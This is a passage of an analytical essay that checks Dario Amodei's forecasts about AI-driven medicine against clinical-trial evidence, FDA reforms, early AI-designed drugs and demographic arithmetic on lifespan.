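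Mahajan's own company tries to predict which patients will respond to a drug. About 95% of cancer drugs fail, and he would count a fall to 70% as success, because it would mean six times as many working drugs from the same number of candidates. Choosing the right patients can also produce the large effects that Amodei's argument depends on, without any improvement in the drug itself. Suppose a drug has an effect size of 0.8 in a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average effect across all patients is about 0.2, so the trial needs about 400 people per arm. If a test could identify the responders in advance, 25 per arm would be enough, although the researchers would have to screen about 200 people to find the 50 they need.

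Mahajan describes two other approaches. The company Unlearn.AI uses records from past trials to simulate a control group, so that a new trial needs fewer people on placebo. Other companies look for biomarkers that would predict, a few months into a trial, an outcome that might otherwise take years to appear. His main example is Alzheimer's, where a marker reliable enough for regulators to accept would shorten trials, as bone density could for osteoporosis.

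All of this depends on data from people, which are hard to get. Past trials often measured only one or two biomarkers and may have thrown the tissue samples away, and companies don't like to share what they kept. But Artera AI used samples from other companies' old Phase III trials to build a test that predicts which men with prostate cancer will respond to a hormone-blocking treatment. The FDA, the American drug regulator, cleared the test for use. Mahajan has a commercial interest in this approach but says it is "not obviously true that any of it has borne fruit yet".

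He is more cautious about Amodei's broader claims. He finds them "directionally true" in fields where people can check the answers, but thinks biology has few such fields. He also notes that hundreds of thousands of researchers already search the literature for connections, and are good at it.

### What Amodei asked of regulators, and what the FDA has changed

By 2026 Amodei was giving regulation more weight. He told Patel that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he repeated that drugs with larger effects would shorten some trials without reform. But he warned that otherwise AI would overload a system designed for drugs that often fail and often cause harm.

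Amodei asks the FDA and its European counterpart to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slower tests. He lists:

- models of how a drug moves through the body and acts on it;
- predictions of toxicity, to avoid tests in several animal species;
- better choice of doses, so that trials can test fewer of them;
- validation of biomarkers using large datasets;
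- simulated control groups;
- new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and diseases that destroy nerve cells.

He also wants more flexible forms of accelerated approval for treatments that turn out to work extremely well.

This brings Amodei considerably closer to Teslo's position. Both now say that better drugs won't be enough without reform, and both want more surrogate endpoints. But most of Amodei's list replaces experiments with computation, whereas Teslo wants more and earlier experiments in people. She recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the researchers only notify the regulator. American researchers usually need both an ethics review and an application to the FDA. Industry leaders have told her informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast. Amodei doesn't propose anything like this,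 and his standards for validating biomarkers would not require companies to share their trial data.

The FDA had already started on some of these changes. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on how companies should show that an AI model is credible enough to support a decision about a drug. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of medicines, in favour of methods including computer models of toxicity. In February 2026 its leaders said that the default requirement for approval would become one strong trial with supporting evidence, instead of the traditional two trials. Dropping the second trial could save companies a great deal of money, but it will save less time, because companies often run the two trials side by side and researchers testing an osteoporosis drug would still have to wait for fractures to occur.

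### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Two drugs give an early indication of what happens when AI-assisted designs reach patients.

Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that in a Phase IIa trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks than at the start. That is impressive because lung function normally falls in this disease. In a larger trial of Boehringer Ingelheim's drug nerandomilast, patients on the higher dose still lost an average of 114.7 mL over a year, according to the managed care journal AJMC (2025). But the rentosertib trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups, and 12 weeks is a short time in this disease.

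Insilico announced the start of Phase III in July 2026. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* gives the planned size as 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks. The nerandomilast trial had 1,177 patients and also measured its main result at 52 weeks. The new trial is about a quarter of the size, partly because nerandomilast's makers tested two doses, but Insilico has to follow each patient for just as long. Even if it recruited everyone on the first day, this phase alone would take the whole year that Amodei allows for a drug.

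Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. People often list it among AI-designed drugs, although its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, relied heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind, alongside machine learning. In Phase III results that AJMC reported in December 2025, about 30% of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks.

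Takeda then tested zasocitinib directly against Sotyktu, an older drug that blocks the same enzyme. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported in June that zasocitinib was more effective. At 16 weeks it had completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). This is good evidence for Amodei's expectation that better design will produce larger effects, though it is a single case and only partly due to AI.

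The zasocitinib example is less encouraging about speed. A trial with about 60 patients per arm would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 35% versus 14%. Takeda's results cover nearly 3,000 patients because the company also had to compare the drug with a placebo and another treatment, and to look for less common side effects. The FDA has given zasocitinib a priority review and is due to decide in mid-March 2027, about 15 months after Takeda announced the first Phase III results. The paperwork, the extra comparison and the review will have taken longer than Amodei's estimate for the entire process.

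No regulator seems to have approved an AI-designed drug by December 2026, though that depends on how much of the design AI must do for a drug to count. Zasocitinib could reasonably be called the first if the FDA approves it in March.

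## December 2026: the disease and lifespan predictions against the record

A better psoriasis pill is a long way from the end of most disease, which Amodei was forecasting in stronger terms by the autumn of 2026. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*, that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported the same range later that month. On 10 November Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in, he thought, less than a decade. The founders' letter to investors was more careful. It describes AI as "potentially curing" such diseases, according to Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*

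The final deadline has hardly moved since 2024. Amodei wrote then that everything on his list might happen in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI came early, or between 2031 and 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. But in June 2026 Amodei still expected powerful AI in a year or two if AI kept improving at its usual rate. Adding his 5 to 10 years gives a range of about 2032 to 2038, so by his own reasoning the final deadline should be about two years later.

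The video also promised more than the essay. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay set a different goal for each disease. Amodei expected some rare cancers to persist. He hoped Alzheimer's could be prevented but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. For heart disease, he predicted only better treatment.

### The drug industry's replies

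Some drug executives had objected even before the video. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, which sells the first approved CRISPR medicine, called such forecasts "complete BS". Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to analyse 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a viable drug. Amodei could answer that this tested AI as a data analysis tool, whereas he is predicting a virtual biologist. The result is still discouraging for anyone who thinks companies' data already contain the answers.

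Dave Ricks, head of Eli Lilly, replied to the video in a post that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei's*. He wrote that such an outcome would be amazing but was "not likely". He said the map of biology was largely blank and that "randomized human proof" was the slowest part of the work. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, and Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, both called the ten-year goal impossible.

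Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, told MIT Technology Review that the company wants to get twice as many promising drugs through late-stage trials, and that AI is already contributing, but slowly. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, also repeats the magazine's verdict that seven years of human testing make Amodei's schedule impossible. That goes slightly too far, since a drug that entered trials in 2029 could reach patients in 2036 on the usual timetable, though even a cure would take some years after that to eliminate a disease.

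### Infectious disease

Amodei predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. He reasons that there was enormous progress against infections in the 20th century and that mRNA technology points towards "vaccines for anything". He makes an exception for fast-evolving germs, such as the drug-resistant strains that breed in hospitals, and says that eradication everywhere would also depend on reducing poverty.

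Lenacapavir, a recent drug injected twice a year to prevent HIV infection, comes close to what Amodei has in mind. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 women who received it caught the virus. Researchers stopped the comparison early because the result was so clear, as expected from Amodei's argument about strong drugs. Even so, the FDA did not approve the drug for prevention until June 2025, about four years after the trial began in 2021.

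His forecast also depends on people taking the medicines. Amodei argues that biomedicine has an unusually good record here, because treatments "generally are successfully deployed and used" once they exist. Measles doesn't fit this claim well. Two doses of a cheap vaccine prevent about 97% of cases, but around 95% of people must have them to stop outbreaks. Coverage among American children starting school fell from about 95% before the pandemic to 92.5% in the 2024–25 school year. In 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most in over thirty years, and three people died.

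Governments can refuse a technology too. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. The decision did not affect other uses of mRNA, and companies can still fund vaccines themselves, but it withdrew public money from the technology Amodei had given as his main reason for optimism.

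Elsewhere the obstacle is poverty. The World Health Organization estimates that tuberculosis killed 1.23 million people in 2024 and malaria about 610,000, although existing drugs can cure most cases of both. Amodei discusses poverty in another part of his essay, where he also mentions the anti-vaccine movement. His claim about deployment is probably right for treatments that sick people want. It is weaker for prevention, where healthy people have to take something for a benefit they may never notice, and much of his list is prevention.

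### Cancer

Amodei expects AI to eliminate most cancer, and thinks deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. He argues that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades, so human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century, and AI would only have to make that happen sooner. But he calls cancer varied and adaptive, and probably the hardest of these diseases to destroy completely.

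A steady fall of 2% a year leaves 0.98ⁿ of the original death rate after n years. That is a 64% reduction after 50 years and 87% after 100, so "most" is fair. A 95% reduction would take about 148 years, so even a full compressed century on this trend would fall short of his figure. Death rates would have to fall by 26% every year to reach it in ten calendar years.

The real trend is also slower than 2%. The US cancer death rate has fallen 34% since 1991, according to the American Cancer Society, which averages about 1.3% a year. At that pace, it would fall 73% in a century. Much of the decline came from people quitting smoking, a gain that new drugs can't reproduce.

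New cases are a bigger problem for the forecast, because they have hardly fallen even as deaths have. In the United States the overall rate has been fairly flat in recent years, but it has risen among women and younger adults. Worldwide, the Global Burden of Disease study estimated in 2025 that annual cases would rise from 18.5 million in 2023 to 30.5 million in 2050, mainly because populations are growing and ageing.

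Still, very large reductions are possible for some cancers. A Scottish study published in 2024 found no cases of cervical cancer among women fully vaccinated at age 12 or 13 against HPV, the virus that causes nearly all of it. Amodei's hope for treatments fitted to each tumour's genes also has early support. Moderna and Merck make an mRNA vaccine based on the mutations in a patient's melanoma. In January 2026 they reported that adding it to a standard drug had cut the risk of recurrence or death by 49% over five years. The trial had only 157 patients, all of whom had already had their tumours surgically removed. Halving that risk in one cancer would be a big advance for those patients, but Amodei's figure requires a twentyfold reduction across nearly all cancers.

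### Genetic disease

Amodei predicts that embryo screening will prevent genetic diseases very effectively, and that a safer descendant of CRISPR will cure most people already living with one. He thinks diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to be cured.

The best evidence for the second half of this came seven months after the essay. KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with CPS1 deficiency, which stops the liver from clearing ammonia and kills about half of affected babies early in life. Doctors led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru designed a treatment for KJ's mutation. It used base editing, a form of CRISPR that changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. Tiny fat particles carried the editor to the liver. The team took about six months to design, test and make the treatment, and the FDA approved its use in a week.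 KJ received the first of three doses in February 2025. By the time the doctors published the case that May, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medication.

That is very fast for drug development, but the team avoided a trial by treating one dangerously ill child. They also couldn't safely take a sample of the baby's liver to measure how many cells they had corrected.

The harder problem is doing this for thousands of mutations, many of which affect only a few people. Ahrens-Nicklas and Musunuru have planned a trial covering several related liver diseases, in which the editor and the fat particles stay much the same and only the guide (the short RNA that directs the editor to its target) changes. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such treatments, and the agency published draft guidance the following February. A developer would need to show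 that:

- a known genetic fault causes the disease;
- the treatment acts on that fault;
- doctors know how the disease progresses without treatment;
- the edit reached its target, where it is possible to check;
- patients improved.

Success in several consecutive patients could then support approval without a conventional large trial. This is close to the flexible approval Amodei wants, and regulators came to it because of a treatment that people designed.

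After that, one remaining obstacle is delivery. Fat particles naturally collect in the liver, but getting an editor into enough cells of the brain, heart or muscles is much harder, as Amodei's caveat suggests. The other obstacle is safety. In November 2025 a patient died after serious liver damage in a trial of a CRISPR treatment from the company Intellia. The FDA had already paused the trial.

Screening embryos is technically easier, but it requires IVF, which accounts for under 3% of American births. Preventing most genetic disease this way would require far more people to conceive through IVF, and Amodei doesn't explain why they would do so within a decade.

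### Alzheimer's and other illnesses

Amodei thinks researchers have struggled to understand Alzheimer's because they can't measure its causes well enough. Once they can, he thinks a fairly simple intervention may prevent it. Measurement has improved. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose the disease, which should make it cheaper to find people for prevention trials.

The trials remain slow. In one published in 2023, researchers gave the antibody solanezumab or a placebo to 1,169 people who had amyloid protein in their brains but no symptoms. After four and a half years, the drug had not slowed cognitive decline.

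A more hopeful result came in March 2025 from people with rare inherited mutations that make early Alzheimer's almost certain. Among 22 people without symptoms who had taken another antibody, gantenerumab, for an average of eight years, the risk of developing symptoms seemed to fall by about half. But the group was tiny, and everyone in this phase received the drug, so the researchers had to compare them with people outside the trial. The result justifies a better trial, which would again take years.

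A shingles vaccine may already be a simple intervention against dementia. In Wales, people born on or after 2 September 1933 could get the vaccine, while slightly older people couldn't. The two groups were otherwise almost identical, so the cut-off worked much like a randomised trial. Researchers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the vaccine had reduced new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. The effect is smaller than Amodei predicts and covers all dementia, not just Alzheimer's, but researchers found it without needing to understand Alzheimer's. Semaglutide, the weight-loss drug, had also looked promising in patients' records, but it failed to slow early Alzheimer's in two trials with about 3,800 people.

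Amodei predicted only better treatment for most other illnesses, which is the most believable part of his list. He cited GLP-1 drugs, which include semaglutide, as progress against obesity and diabetes. Gallup surveys suggest that obesity among American adults fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37% in 2025 as use of these drugs spread. The age-adjusted US death rate from heart disease fell by about two thirds between 1970 and 2022. But heart disease still kills more Americans than anything else, so the trend supports the essay's modest wording far better than the video's.

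GLP-1 drugs also count towards what Amodei calls biological freedom, meaning control over weight, appearance and reproduction. Control over reproduction is less advanced. In 2025 scientists in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells, but only about 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

### A lifespan of 150

The boldest prediction is that the human lifespan will double to about 150 years. Amodei calls another doubling "on trend" because life expectancy (the average age at death implied by current death rates) rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century.

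Amodei concedes that the earlier rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and that slowing ageing would need different methods. In the United States, life expectancy at birth rose by about 30 years between 1900 and 2000, from 47 to 77. Remaining life expectancy at 65 rose by only about six years, from 12 to 18. Childhood deaths in rich countries are now so rare that preventing all of them would add less than a year to life expectancy at birth. He argues that a long trend usually combines many different causes, so science would probably find a new way to continue this one.

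Jay Olshansky and colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* in *Nature Aging* in October 2024, the same month as the essay. They studied the eight countries with the longest-lived people, along with Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Gains in life expectancy had slowed in most of these places. The researchers judged it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would reach 100 in this century. Their conclusion assumes that nobody finds a way to slow ageing substantially, whereas Amodei predicts that someone will. So the paper is strong evidence against "on trend", but it provides little evidence about what a real anti-ageing drug could do.

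Other researchers expect much longer lives. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about 2.5 years per decade since 1840, repeatedly passing limits that experts had called final. Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, expects drugs to slow ageing, and on that basis has a long-running bet with Olshansky that somebody born before 2001 will reach 150.

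Neither position goes as far as Amodei's. At Oeppen and Vaupel's pace, life expectancy rises 25 years in a century, so a 75-year increase would take three centuries. Austad predicts only that at least one person will reach 150, while Amodei predicts that this will be a typical lifespan. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122.

An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would therefore shift the curve of risk against age eight years later, giving a 78-year-old the risk that a 70-year-old has now. A 75-year shift would require cutting the risk at every age by a factor of 2^(75/8), or about 660.

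| Cut in death risk at every adult age | Years added to life |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 95% | 35 |
| 99% | 53 |
| 99.85% (about 660-fold) | 75 |

If medicine cut the death rate from every cause by 95%, as Amodei predicts for cancer, American life expectancy would rise by about 35 years, from 79 to about 114. Curing diseases one at a time would therefore not be enough to reach 150. For life expectancy to be that high, an 80-year-old would have to be less likely to die in a given year than a ten-year-old is now.

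Slowing ageing itself is more promising, because the benefit grows over time. Suppose a drug made the risk of death double every 16 years rather than every eight. A person who started it at 30 would reach the risk that 80-year-olds face today at 130, and a person who started at 60 would reach it at 100. Such a drug would get the young much of the way to Amodei's figure but do far less for people who are already old, unless it could also reverse damage.

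Amodei writes that existing drugs increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% with limited ill effects. The study he links to, published in *Nature* in 2024, used mice. Blocking an inflammatory protein called IL-11 from the equivalent of late middle age raised median lifespan by 22.5% in males and 25% in females. Median lifespan is the age by which half the animals have died, so it can rise even if maximum lifespan doesn't. In 2025 another team combined two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, and extended both median and maximum lifespan in mice by around 30%. The low end of his range is reasonable for mice, but these studies don't support 50%.

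Mice may also be a poor guide to humans. Many laboratory mice die of cancer, and both drugs in the combination suppress tumours, so some of the gain may come from preventing that one disease. Amodei also argues that long lives are biologically possible because some turtles live for 200 years. But turtles evolved slow ageing over millions of years, and a drug would have to produce a similar effect in an adult human.

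### Biomarkers of ageing

Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker of ageing, a way to measure how fast a body is ageing without waiting for illness or death. Without one, it would take a long time to show that even an extraordinary drug works.

If 70-year-olds with a 2% yearly risk of death took the drug that halves the rate of ageing, after five years their bodies would have aged two and a half years less than the comparison group's, but only about 11% fewer of them would have died than expected. By the rule of thumb used earlier for fractures, a trial would need to observe about 2,400 deaths and so enroll roughly 21,000 people. A ten-year trial would need only about 2,200 people, but that one test would take Amodei's entire decade.

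The best-known candidates for a biomarker are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical tags on DNA. Their results still conflict. In the CALERIE trial, healthy adults ate about 12% fewer calories for two years. One clock, which measures the pace of ageing, showed it slowing by 2 to 3%, while others showed no significant change. Researchers can't tell which result was right until they know how long the participants live.

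Amodei also specifies that the biomarker must be "non-Goodhart-able". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. One example is torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol by 72%. Doctors expected it to prevent heart attacks, which are less common in people with high levels. But in a trial of 15,000 people, more of those who took it died than of those who didn't. An anti-ageing drug could similarly improve the reading on an ageing clock without slowing ageing.

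AI could help find better markers by comparing old blood samples with what later happened to the people who gave them. Many long-running studies have kept such samples, so some of the follow-up is already done. But these records can show only which markers predict death in people who never took an anti-ageing drug. To learn whether lowering a marker with a drug also lengthens life, researchers would have to give people the drug and follow them for years.

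Amodei admits in a footnote that lifespan might double within the 5 to 10 years without anyone being able to confirm it. A 70-year-old who began a perfect treatment in 2030 would not turn 150 until 2110.
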